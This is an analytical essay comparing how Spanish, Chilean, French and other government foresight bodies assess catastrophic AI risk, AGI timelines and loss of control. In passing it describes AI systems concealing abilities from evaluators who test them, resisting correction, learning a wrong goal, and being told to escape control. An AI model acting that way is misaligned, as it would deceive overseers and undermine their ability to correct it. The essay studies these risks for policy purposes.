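# Catastrophic AI risk in German, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish government foresight

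## The reports, the bodies that write them, and the English-language terms of comparison

Strategic foresight is the organised study of possible futures, done to inform present decisions. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects, usually for a parliament or a government. Public bodies in France, Germany, Austria, Spain, Chile, Japan and South Korea practise one or both, and over the past decade they have published many reports on artificial intelligence in their own languages. Some reports deal with catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale. A few also discuss existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

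The vocabulary for these dangers developed largely in English. An official in Paris or Seoul who writes about "alignment" or "loss of control" has to find an equivalent or borrow the English term. Governments are now trying to agree on how to handle these dangers, so it matters whether their advisers mean the same things. To judge that, readers need to know who wrote each report, whom it was written for, and what the English terms mean. English-speaking officials have not agreed on those meanings.

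### How a report comes about

*Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021), a paper from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines strategic foresight as the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision ...". A foresight team looks for early signs of change (horizon scanning), builds several scenarios and asks what each would mean for policies now in preparation, whereas a forecaster commits to the outcome that looks most likely.

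Spain's Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia illustrates the method with the country's ageing population in *Miramos al futuro para cambiar el presente* ("We look to the future to change the present"). In the "possible" future, employment and productivity follow their past trends, and by 2050 Spain has 3.7 million fewer people of working age and 1.1 million fewer in work, while its economy grows by about 0.3% a year. The office then sets a "desirable" future, with an employment rate of 80%, a 50% rise in productivity and growth of 1.5% a year, and designs policies to get from the first to the second.

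*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), from the UK Government Office for Science, combines five uncertainties into five scenarios for 2030. The uncertainties are how capable AI systems are, who owns and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how well states cooperate. In one scenario AI disappoints its investors. In another a company sells a system as human-level AI, and evaluators cannot tell whether it is concealing something because it recognises the test. The scenarios contain no new government action, so that policymakers can test their own ideas against them. Most of the experts consulted thought a good outcome would require government action, so the office deliberately left out largely benign futures. In the companion *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (Annex C), the office acknowledges that, although it consulted over 70 experts, it worked quickly to be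 ready for a summit in November 2023 and may have missed some evidence.

Technology assessment starts from a particular technology and a particular client. The Bundestag (2025) describes how it works in the German parliament. Any parliamentary group or committee can propose a topic to the research committee. A panel of rapporteurs, one from each group, prepares the decision by consensus, which gives every party a say over what gets studied. The committee then agrees a budget and a timetable with the head of the Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung (TAB), the office that does the work. TAB's researchers, who bring in outside experts on particular questions, are asked to identify where a technology could cause social conflict, where parliament may need to act, and what it could do.

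Each finished TAB report goes to the committees its subject concerns. Between 2017 and March 2022, the research committee led the discussion of five reports, and the health and environment committees led on three each. The digital committee took part in discussing eight but led on none. No one is obliged to act on the reports. *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations*, a 2025 OECD paper by Tõnurist and Orlik, found that few governments use foresight methods systematically, and that the governments that do so connect them too weakly to policymaking.

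### Who writes, and for whom

Three of the bodies in this comparison advise parliaments and do not speak for governments. France's OPECST (Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques) serves both the Senate and the National Assembly, according to TAB's *EPTA Directors' Meeting in Angers, France*. Its members are deputies and senators, and they sign its reports. Germany's TAB sits outside the parliamentary administration. The Bundestag contracts the work to a research institute in Karlsruhe, partly to stay close to existing expertise and partly to reduce the risk of party influence. Austria's Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) belongs to the Austrian Academy of Sciences and, according to ITA's *Full EPTA membership for Austria*, represents the country in EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment. OPECST's reports therefore have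 the backing of elected politicians, while researchers are responsible for those of TAB and ITA.

Spain's National Office of Foresight and Strategy, which produced the ageing scenarios, comes much closer to doing so. The government created it in January 2020, with no earlier tradition to build on. It is part of the prime minister's cabinet office and reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Its staff choose subjects by how far a trend could transform society and how much it matters to citizens, and they validate their drafts with outside experts. Spain's parliament has a separate adviser, Oficina C, which is the one that attends the annual EPTA meeting of directors (2025).

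Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) is the only ministry on the list. Its AI reports come largely from panels of outside experts that it convenes. The reports carry the ministry's name but do not have the standing of cabinet decisions.

The remaining bodies advise, mostly on science and industrial policy:

- Chile's CTCI council (the national council for science, technology, knowledge and innovation) advises the president on long-term strategy.
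- Japan's NISTEP, a research institute within the education and science ministry, runs large recurring surveys in which experts estimate when future technologies will arrive.
- JST-CRDS is a think tank inside the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which funds research. It recommends what to fund.
- KISTEP, a Korean state institute, evaluates and plans public research, and carries out the technology assessments that Korean law requires.
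- SPRi, also Korean, studies software policy.
- ETRI is a large Korean public laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. Its engineers build AI systems, and a policy group within it writes about them.

Comparing French and German reports with Japanese and Korean ones also means comparing advisers to parliaments with ministries and the institutes around them. Parliaments want to know what they might have to regulate, whereas science ministries tend to ask what they should fund, which leads to different amounts of attention to disaster. EPTA has 25 member organisations, by the count in POST's *International work*, a page from the British parliament's science office, and its associate members include Japanese, Korean and Chilean bodies. EPTA's *Organisational rules* lists these as the research bureau of Japan's parliamentary library, Korea's National Assembly Futures Institute and the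 advisory service of Chile's congressional library, none of which is among the bodies above.

### The English-language terms

The best available English-language standard of comparison is the International AI Safety Report, which began with a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

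Malicious use is what most people call misuse. Bengio and colleagues define it as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally, and they discuss four kinds: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Because the definition requires intent, it covers a fraudster who uses AI to clone a voice but not a benefits office that harms many people by relying in good faith on a faulty system.

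A malfunction is a failure of the system to operate as its developer or user intended. The category includes ordinary unreliability, such as made-up facts and broken code, as well as loss of control. The glossary defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The chapter on the subject describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". This slightly different wording more easily covers a disaster that people could reverse at enormous cost.

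Bengio and colleagues argue that such a scenario requires three things: the system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans; it must have a propensity to use them that way; and people must have deployed it with enough access to do damage. Experts disagree about all of this. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others expect that the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The chapter covers only "active" loss of control, in which the system undermines its overseers. In "passive" loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Bengio and colleagues treat part of that under systemic risks, as a threat to human autonomy.

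Misuse and loss of control can also overlap. Someone could instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or because they believe AI should be free of it. That would be a malicious use that results in loss of control, so it has no obvious single place in the three-way division.

Alignment is the propensity of a system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Bengio and colleagues note that, depending on the context, these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A chatbot that writes a virus at a user's request is aligned with that user's intentions but not with society's. Misalignment can also arise without a bad actor. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had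 learned the wrong goal.

Systemic risks, the third category, come from the widespread use of AI. The examples are its effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

Several languages have only one word for both safety and security, so the English terms need defining. In engineering, safety usually means protection from accidents and unintended behaviour, and security means protection from attackers. The Report's glossary instead defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through either malfunction or malicious misuse, and security as resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's code. "AI safety" therefore has a wider and a narrower sense even in English.

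### Where English-language officials disagree

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions of loss of control from laws, official frameworks and research papers, hoping to find one that policymakers could use, but found no consensus. Some definitions require an AI more intelligent than people, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Some refer to control and others to oversight, which is weaker than control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is permanent, whereas the International AI Safety Report defines it as leaving no clear way to regain control.

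The broadest definition Stix and colleagues collected comes from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It covers a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, that includes a customer-service bot that offers an unauthorized discount. Stix and colleagues reserve the phrase "strict loss of control" for maximally severe and permanent events such as human extinction, and propose two milder grades, "deviation" and "bounded" loss of control. An English sentence about loss of control can refer to almost anything in this range, so a translator has to guess which meaning is intended.

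The categories vary as much as the definitions. The International AI Safety Report classes loss of control as a kind of malfunction. The EU code classes it as a systemic risk, because the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, not for the diffuse social effects that Bengio and colleagues have in mind. The British government used two schemes in one set of papers. In its main discussion paper for the 2023 summit, loss of control has its own heading beside misuse and societal harms, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. In the annex, the Government Office for Science listed eight categories.

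That list separates risks that later English writing tends to merge. It lists new capabilities for a malicious actor separately from "misapplication by a non-malicious actor", which covers the benefits office acting in good faith. It also distinguishes between overreliance that people cannot later undo and a loss of human control and oversight followed by harmful actions from an autonomous model. Another risk on the list is that public worry about AI will keep society from gaining some of its benefits.

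The office found insufficient evidence to rule out that future AI systems could pose an existential threat if "misaligned or inadequately controlled", but it reported that many experts thought this very unlikely. It described three ways this could happen: a misaligned system resists correction; one company's technology comes to run several critical systems, which then fail; or people become irreversibly dependent on machines that nobody fully understands. Only the first looks much like the loss of control described in the 2026 Report.

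Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also differ. The British office defined it as human-level performance or better across "most" cognitive tasks, while Bengio and colleagues define it as such performance across "all or almost all" of them. A system could meet the first definition years before the second. The office also doubted that AGI was a productive focus, since a model could be dangerous without being an AGI.

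### What the comparison can and cannot isolate

Reports in the same language can come from governments that face different problems. Those in German come from both Berlin and Vienna, and those in Spanish from Madrid and Santiago. The French reports come mostly from one office of one parliament and tell us little about Quebec or Brussels. English is the hardest language to tie to particular countries. The chair of the International AI Safety Report works in Montréal, one of its two lead writers works at a French research institute, and France, Germany, Spain, Chile, Japan and South Korea all nominated members of the panel that advised on it. An international group working in English settled on the report's terms, so it would be wrong to call them British or American.

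A report is not government policy. The British annex carries the words "Not a statement of government policy" under its title, and the 2026 Report makes no policy recommendations. If a French parliamentary office plays down a danger, it does not follow that the French government will oppose a treaty about it.

Differences in publication date may distort the comparison more than anything else. Some of the Japanese and French reports appeared before ChatGPT, and a 2017 report that treats human-level AI as remote may only show what most specialists thought at the time. Descriptions in the English-language reports also changed quickly. In October 2023 the Government Office for Science described software agents that frequently got stuck in a loop, and by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote of agents that reliably finished some programming tasks of about half an hour. Their evidence stops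 in December 2025, so their judgement that current systems could not bring about a loss of control is a year old.

The reports also differ in purpose. The British team deliberately excluded pleasant futures, while the Spanish office exists to work towards desirable ones, so the British report will seem gloomier whatever officials in either country privately believe. The 2026 Report covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harms that its 2025 edition included. It leaves broader concerns to other assessments, including that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the panel's preliminary report of July 2026. A German study that is mostly about discrimination was written to meet a different request, so the absence of extinction from it is weak evidence of disbelief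 in that risk.

Ideally, the reports compared would share a date, client and task and differ only in language. Almost no pair comes close, apart from a document and its official translation. For other pairs, a difference in wording counts as a difference in thinking only where the text gives reasons for it, so the arguments in each report deserve more weight than its vocabulary.

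## Whether human-level AI will arrive: Spanish-language foresight

How much danger a government sees in AI depends partly on how capable it expects AI to become. *HispanIA 2040* (2025), by the Spanish prime minister's foresight office, the Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia, argues that policy can disregard human-level AI. The study mainly examines how AI could help Spain with productivity, public services, the environment, security and inequality.

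### The Spanish argument

Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez opens the study by writing that "el algo no se convertirá en alguien" (the something will not become a someone), at least not in the coming decades. He writes that artificial general intelligence does not exist and probably will not this century. He calls the delay good news because it gives governments and civil society time to debate, legislate and set limits. He worries instead about "una IA desgobernada" (an ungoverned AI), which could destroy jobs, widen inequality and even degrade democracy. He therefore argues that Spain should lead the adoption of AI and keep it under the control of public authorities.

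Sánchez seems to use *desgobernada* to describe an industry outside state control rather than a machine outside its operators' control, since the alternative he offers is an AI that serves workers and the welfare state instead of a few international corporations. The introduction does warn of "cajas negras fuera del control humano" (black boxes outside human control), but it attributes them to development without public supervision.

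The office also concedes that AI may acquire abilities within a few years that nobody yet contemplates, but it thinks starting from current technology is more useful for public policy. Its productivity estimate takes this approach, using steps that readers can check even if they dispute them. The office took the ten most common occupations in each sector, kept those most exposed to AI, and used an American database to break them down into tasks. It marked the tasks that AI could speed up and applied the gains found in two experiments, up to 40% for writing and almost 14% for customer service. It estimated that workers who use the technology become 4% to 13% more productive.

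The dangers the office lists follow from this picture. If small companies and less educated workers fail to adopt AI, Spain loses competitiveness and inequality grows. The office considers it almost certain that wealth and capital income will become less equally distributed in any case. It concludes that AI's arrival "no será una revolución exponencial e incontrolable" (will not be an exponential, uncontrollable revolution) and expects a gradual process that the public sector can steer. Most of its twelve proposed actions promote adoption, through subsidies for small firms, training, shared data and Spanish-built models. The rest include higher taxes on wealth, a protocol for cyber incidents and a treaty on autonomous weapons. The closest to a safety measure for advanced AI is a set of auditing tools that AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, would use to check models for bias, transparency,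 *seguridad*, fairness and respect for fundamental rights.

### Do most experts agree?

Sánchez's good news depends on the delay being real, and the study gives several versions of that forecast. Sánchez writes that AGI will probably not exist this century. The introduction goes further, saying that although uncertainty is high, most experts agree ("la mayoría de expertos coincide") that an AI able to replace and control us will not exist this century. The chapter on inequality says most experts place AGI decades away ("a décadas de distancia"). That is quite a different claim, because an AGI built in 2055 would be decades away and still arrive well before 2100.

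The statement about most experts comes with a chart and an endnote. The chart shows AI systems' scores on tests such as handwriting and image recognition, which are not evidence of what experts expect. According to the endnote, some leading experts think AI could surpass people at every economically relevant task within 5 to 20 years, while others think the fundamental limits of present systems will prevent the automation of many tasks for the foreseeable future. The endnote doesn't identify a majority view, and neither group, as the office describes it, commits to a date after 2100.

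The endnote cites the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report and an article by its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), Bengio calls for national regulation, international agreements and publicly funded safety research, some of it classified. One danger he wants to avert is loss of control of powerful AI, whether intentional or not. Bengio wrote in a statement to US senators that he and the two researchers with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, place AGI between a few years and a few decades away. LeCun is a well-known sceptic about AI catastrophe, so this range is not limited to people who fear the technology.

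The Spanish office cites Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), by Max Roser, for its claim that AGI is decades away. The article relies mainly on a 2022 survey that asked 356 experts when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Half gave a date before 2061, and 90% gave one within a hundred years. Roser concludes that there is no consensus and that the uncertainty "cuts both ways". He says human-level AI may take a very long time or may leave little time to prepare, but the office draws only on the first possibility.

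Other surveys suggest the same. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from 2019. In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and compared the answers with those from their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

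| Survey year | Source | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | "High-level machine intelligence" | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better | 2060 |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 |
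| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |

The 2116 date is the best evidence for Spain's position. If the AI that experts supposedly rule out is one that could replace us in every job, the typical forecast does fall after this century. But Grace and colleagues find the gap of about seventy years between the two 2023 answers surprising, because a machine that does every task better should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. They suspect that the wording matters. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions and showing how widely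 individual respondents differ. The respondents who gave a 50% chance by 2116 also gave a 10% chance by 2037, three years before the horizon in the Spanish study's title.

None of these dates is very reliable on its own. In the 2023 survey, respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI. On narrower questions, both specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) underestimated how fast AI would improve on three standard tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

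The office complains in a note that the media repeat AI companies' claims without scrutiny, and it has a point. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the average expert expects slower progress than the heads of those companies do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted systems better than almost all people at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Distrusting that schedule is reasonable, but it does not make the office's own schedule the experts' view. The official English web page, the National Office of Foresight and Strategy's *HispanIA 2040*, refers only to "substantial uncertainty" about whether AI can approximate human intelligence, which is much easier to defend.

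Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. The Spanish office describes AGI as covering all human capacities and skills, whereas the English-language definitions cover only cognitive tasks. Someone whose definition also includes empathy and physical skill will expect AGI to arrive later.

### The "uncertain" abilities and the record of 2026

The Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia sorts AI's abilities into three columns. The first covers what AI does now, which includes processing language, generating content and speeding up scientific work. In the near future, the office expects AI to judge whether content is true, simulate realistic scenarios, recognise complex emotions and explain its own processes. The third column lists abilities it considers uncertain: original scientific knowledge, self-awareness and will, emotions and empathy, and deep cultural understanding. In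 a note on scientific knowledge, the office explains that it is unknown whether AI can match human originality and intuition "más allá de patrones preexistentes" (beyond pre-existing patterns).

By December 2026 original scientific knowledge no longer belonged in that column. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. These problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and each carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

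This case is not a clean test of originality, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. A better example, and a very direct answer to the office's doubt, is an OpenAI system's proof in October of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of computation. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new.

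Experimental evidence is more limited and comes mostly from AI research itself. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had a model design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task.

The other entries in the column are as uncertain as before. A proof is no evidence either way on whether the system that found it is aware of anything. But the study tends to treat awareness and ability as one question. The introduction lists instinct, creativity, empathy and consciousness as hard to replicate, and concludes that the something will *never* be a someone, a stronger claim than the one Sánchez makes. A system can do a person's work without being a person. Danger does not depend on being a person either, because a machine could meet all three of Bengio and colleagues'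 conditions for a loss of control without feeling anything.

The office also thinks AI is unlikely to replace most skilled workers by 2040, because a skilled job combines several complex tasks that no AI can carry out and coordinate alone. The Remote Labor Index tests something close to this by giving AI agents real freelance projects and measuring how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%, so the office's premise was sound at the time. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3%. Most projects still fail, and plenty of skilled work cannot be done remotely, so this is not AGI by the Spanish definition. But the increase removes much of the office's reason for thinking replacement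 unlikely by 2040.

### Can a rule about the present detect a new danger?

The office could say it adopted its rule about evidence to avoid having to predict any of this. Under such a rule, however, a government responds to an ability only after someone has measured it. With biased hiring software, the delay does harm, but the harm builds up gradually and the state can correct it. If an ability could do enormous damage the first time anyone used it, measurement helps only if somebody was already looking. The Spanish office measured teachers' hours, hospital waiting lists and litres of irrigation water, which are sensible things for it to measure but would not reveal a dangerous ability. Even a deliberate search can fail, as in the British scenario where evaluators cannot tell whether a system is concealing something.

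The office also applies its rule unevenly. It expects AI to handle company accounts, tax returns and whole production lines by 2040, expects quantum computing to make AI more powerful, and projects a rise in Spanish ChatGPT users from 4 million to more than 17 million. It warns that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. Some of these forecasts are bold. On wages, it sets out three scenarios, including the mass replacement of skilled workers, and says which it thinks improbable. Foresight offices exist to explore several futures, so it could have treated human-level AI the same way, as an unlikely future worth a few pages.

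There is still a good case for the rule, because predictions about technology are often wrong. The office has a fair example. In 2013 researchers forecast that automation would destroy up to half of American jobs within one or two decades, but employment grew. An office that reports to the prime minister would also be an obvious target for companies promoting their own predictions, and a demand for measured results excludes their promises as well as other people's fears. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) set out the drawbacks of drastic measures and argue that improving ordinary policymaking matters for every future technological harm and for democracy generally. On this view, a competent supervision agency and a working cyber-incident protocol are worth having whether or not AGI arrives.

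This defence seems right about expensive or coercive policies, which ought to rest on strong evidence. It is a much weaker guide to what a government should monitor, because monitoring costs little. The rate at which AI improves can also be measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 about the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The figure was then an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and saw an even chance of eight hours by 2030; the median superforecaster saw an even chance of eight hours by 2028. Spain could keep its insistence on measurement, have AESIA track figures like these alongside tests for dangerous abilities, and decide in advance what result would make it act.

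Even if Sánchez is right about this century and AGI arrives late, that would not justify the office's short list of dangers. A model can be dangerous without being an AGI, as the British office noted, so slow adoption, inequality and weak public supervision may not be the main things to plan for.

### Chile's second-hand futures

The 2024 edition of the Chilean CTCI council's *Reporte de Futuros* (González Ríos, Villarroel Gatica and Díaz Acosta, 2024) condenses recent reports from bodies such as the OECD, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy McKinsey into six global phenomena, one of which is the digital transition. It groups AI with biotechnology and nanotechnology as technologies that bring both possibilities and threats.

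The council hired a Chilean consultancy to prepare the 2026 edition. Ferrada Jiménez, Parraguez Camus and colleagues (2026) compared eleven international reports in *Bases para la actualización del Reporte de Futuros*. They treat AI mainly as a source of national power, bound up with energy and data. They warn that rapid innovation could bring captured regulators, opaque decisions, discrimination, lost privacy and disinformation, and in more extreme scenarios could weaken the minimum conditions for informed public debate. The paper's critical uncertainties include whether a traditional state can survive permanent acceleration and who will control critical digital infrastructure, where "control" means ownership and regulation, much as it does in Madrid. The paper does not list whether machines will match human abilities as a critical uncertainty.

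However, the two countries' advisers disagree about the speed of change. The Spanish office expects AI to arrive gradually and within institutional channels. Ferrada Jiménez and colleagues found that the international reports agree that innovation already outpaces institutions' ability to adapt, which leaves less time to assess effects and correct mistakes. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to prepare early for dangerous AI, regardless of when they expect AGI, but the consultants do not draw that conclusion.

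The consultants' silence about AGI is weak evidence of what Chilean officials believe, because their synthesis reflects the topics covered in the eleven reports it draws on. The consultants also complain that international foresight neglects the Global South and assumes that every state can regulate complex technology. Spain's position is more informative, because the Spanish office raised the question of human-level AI and gave reasons for its answer.

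A lack of vocabulary does not explain the omissions in either country's reports. The Spanish office defines *superinteligencia* in an endnote. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a non-governmental organisation, works in Spanish on global catastrophic risks, including AI.

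## Existential risk: the French parliament's assessment

Spain's foresight office treated human-level AI as a matter for another century. France's parliamentary technology office, OPECST, considers it a real possibility in the medium or long term, and examines what would follow in a report on recent developments in AI, which the Sénat published in November 2024. The three rapporteurs, Patrick Chaize, Corinne Narassiguin and Alexandre Sabatou, interviewed some of the best-known people in the field. They conclude that existential risk is less likely than either of the two uncertain events it depends on, and that some of the people who warn of it are promoting something else. Both arguments have some merit, but neither shows that the risk is small.

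### What the rapporteurs mean by existential risk

The rapporteurs define artificial general intelligence (AGI; in French, *intelligence artificielle générale*, or IAG) as a system able to perform any human cognitive task, which is slightly stricter than the "all or almost all" of Bengio and colleagues. Such a system might then surpass people in all their abilities, a step the rapporteurs call the *singularité*. Their discussion, under a heading that mentions both AGI and "scénarios à la Terminator", also covers the novels and films that have shaped how people picture AGI.

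The rapporteurs use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk. The Sénat report gives this in French as the "destruction de la vie sur Terre" (destruction of life on Earth) or a "perte drastique et irréversible de son potentiel" (drastic and irreversible loss of its potential). Read literally, the definition refers to life in general, so a disaster that killed every human but spared other species would count only under the second half. Elsewhere the rapporteurs write of a threat to human existence, or to humanity as a whole, so they probably mean the same thing as English-language writers. They distinguish existential risk from systemic risk, by which they just mean a very large risk. This is a third meaning of "systemic", different from those in the International AI Safety Report and EU law.

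The rapporteurs quote Bostrom's broad definition but discuss only one way of meeting it. The second half of the definition matters more than their discussion suggests. Irreversible dependence on machines, which the British science office lists as one route to an existential threat, would qualify even if no machine attacked anyone.

### Three camps

The rapporteurs sort opinion into three camps. They took the name of the most worried one, the "techno-pessimists", from an earlier OPECST report.

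| Camp | Leading examples | View of the danger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-pessimists | Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk | AI is an existential risk | A moratorium on research, or enhancing people so that they can keep up with AI |
| Moderate pessimists | Yoshua Bengio | Nobody knows whether AGI will come, but its consequences would be too great to ignore | Preventive measures |
| Techno-optimists | Yann LeCun | Current technology will not produce AGI, and present difficulties matter more | Continued development under pragmatic rules |

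The rapporteurs place two of their interviewees close to the techno-pessimists, though their fears differ. Siméon Campos, of SaferAI, told them that AI would probably cause his death, though he was optimistic about its short-term benefits. Laurent Alexandre, an entrepreneur and essayist, feared that AI would leave more and more people economically useless, leading to violence and a crisis of civilisation. He saw four possible responses to AGI: people could resign themselves to being overtaken, ban the technology, confine it to a digital world where it cannot affect the physical one, or enhance their own brains. He thought brain enhancement was the most likely.

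Bengio is also hard to place. The rapporteurs treat calls for a moratorium as a mark of the techno-pessimists, and their main example is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. The letter had 33,707 signatories by 2024, and the rapporteurs name Bengio among them. Yet they make him the model of the moderates, because he described himself to them as "agnostic" about AGI. His positions are consistent, since a person can be unsure whether AGI will arrive and still want to pause until it is safer. The camps combine an estimate of the danger with a preferred policy, and people who agree on one can disagree on the other.

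The Sénat report considers the moderates' position scientifically better founded than the techno-pessimists', but objects that it still rests on the "postulat" (assumption) of an existential risk. This seems unfair to the moderates, given the reasoning the rapporteurs have just described. In 2017, when researchers invented the type of network behind ChatGPT, nobody foresaw what it would be able to do by 2024. The moderates infer that nobody can rule out AGI either, and that something with such large consequences is worth preparing for. They assume only that the danger is possible, which the rapporteurs also accept.

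The rapporteurs sympathize with the optimists, whose approach, they write, gives realistic political action its full meaning. LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta when they met him, told them that AI was still very far from having common sense, understanding time and the physical world, or acting on its own goals. But even he saw no obstacle to AGI in the long run. Much of his disagreement with Bengio is therefore about when AGI will arrive and how early to start preparing.

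### The chain of possibilities

The rapporteurs base their main conclusion on a ranking of three events by likelihood. They consider AGI possible but "pas du tout certaine" (not at all certain), the singularity possible but less likely, and the existential risk linked to the singularity less likely still.

Most of the rapporteurs' evidence concerns AGI. They write that AGI is "assez probable" (fairly likely) if the scaling laws continue to hold, meaning that AI models keep improving as developers add computing power and data. They then stress that this is a conjecture, that AGI is "not at all certain" and that progress may stall. LeCun and other researchers had warned for years that progress would hit a wall, and in November 2024 a news outlet reported that OpenAI's next model was improving much less than earlier ones had. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that there was no wall.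 The computer scientist Gérard Berry compared AGI to the perfect storage of electricity, which people keep hoping for despite repeated disappointment. The rapporteurs found no rational analysis to justify predicting AGI in the short or medium term.

An example with invented numbers shows what the ranking does and does not establish. Suppose AGI has a probability of 0.5. If it arrives, suppose the chance of a singularity is 0.4, and if that happens, suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.2. The probability of the whole sequence is

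0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04

The singularity has a probability of 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), which gives the same order as the rapporteurs: AGI at 0.5, the singularity at 0.2 and catastrophe at 0.04. Almost any other numbers would also give this order, because each event requires the one before it and so can't be more likely than it. If the three numbers were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, catastrophe would still be the least likely, with a probability of about 0.81. The ranking is correct, but it is compatible with a risk of almost any size.

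A probability of 0.04, or one in 25, is also not small for an event of this kind. No safety authority would license a reactor with those odds of a meltdown. A sceptic can fairly reply that the inputs are made up, that different guesses would give one in a million, and that a government could justify anything by multiplying tiny guessed probabilities by enormous stakes. That is a good reason not to base drastic measures on such a calculation, but it doesn't help the rapporteurs, because someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk can't call it negligible. The ranking alone doesn't support their conclusion that the risk is "très hypothétique" (very hypothetical).

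The parliament's assessment could have included estimates of extinction risk, as it does a few pages later for another uncertain subject, AI's effect on economic growth. There it reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 7% to world output, that a commission advising the French president thought in March 2024 that automation could double France's annual growth, and that the French Treasury considers it too early to say. Comparable figures for extinction appear in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, where between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers, depending on how the question was put, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These answers are no more reliable than the same researchers' dates for AGI, but they give some idea of how large specialists think the risk is.

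The three probabilities also affect one another. Suppose that progress since 2024 persuades someone to raise the first from 0.5 to 0.9. If the other two stay the same, the result rises from 0.04 to 0.072. But whatever brought AGI sooner, such as AI systems that speed up AI research, would probably also make it easier for AI to surpass people. If the second probability rose to 0.7, the result would be 0.126, about three times the original. The second probability may need to be high anyway, because the rapporteurs define the singularity as surpassing people, and a machine that already matched them at every cognitive task, and that its owners could copy and run faster, might soon do that.

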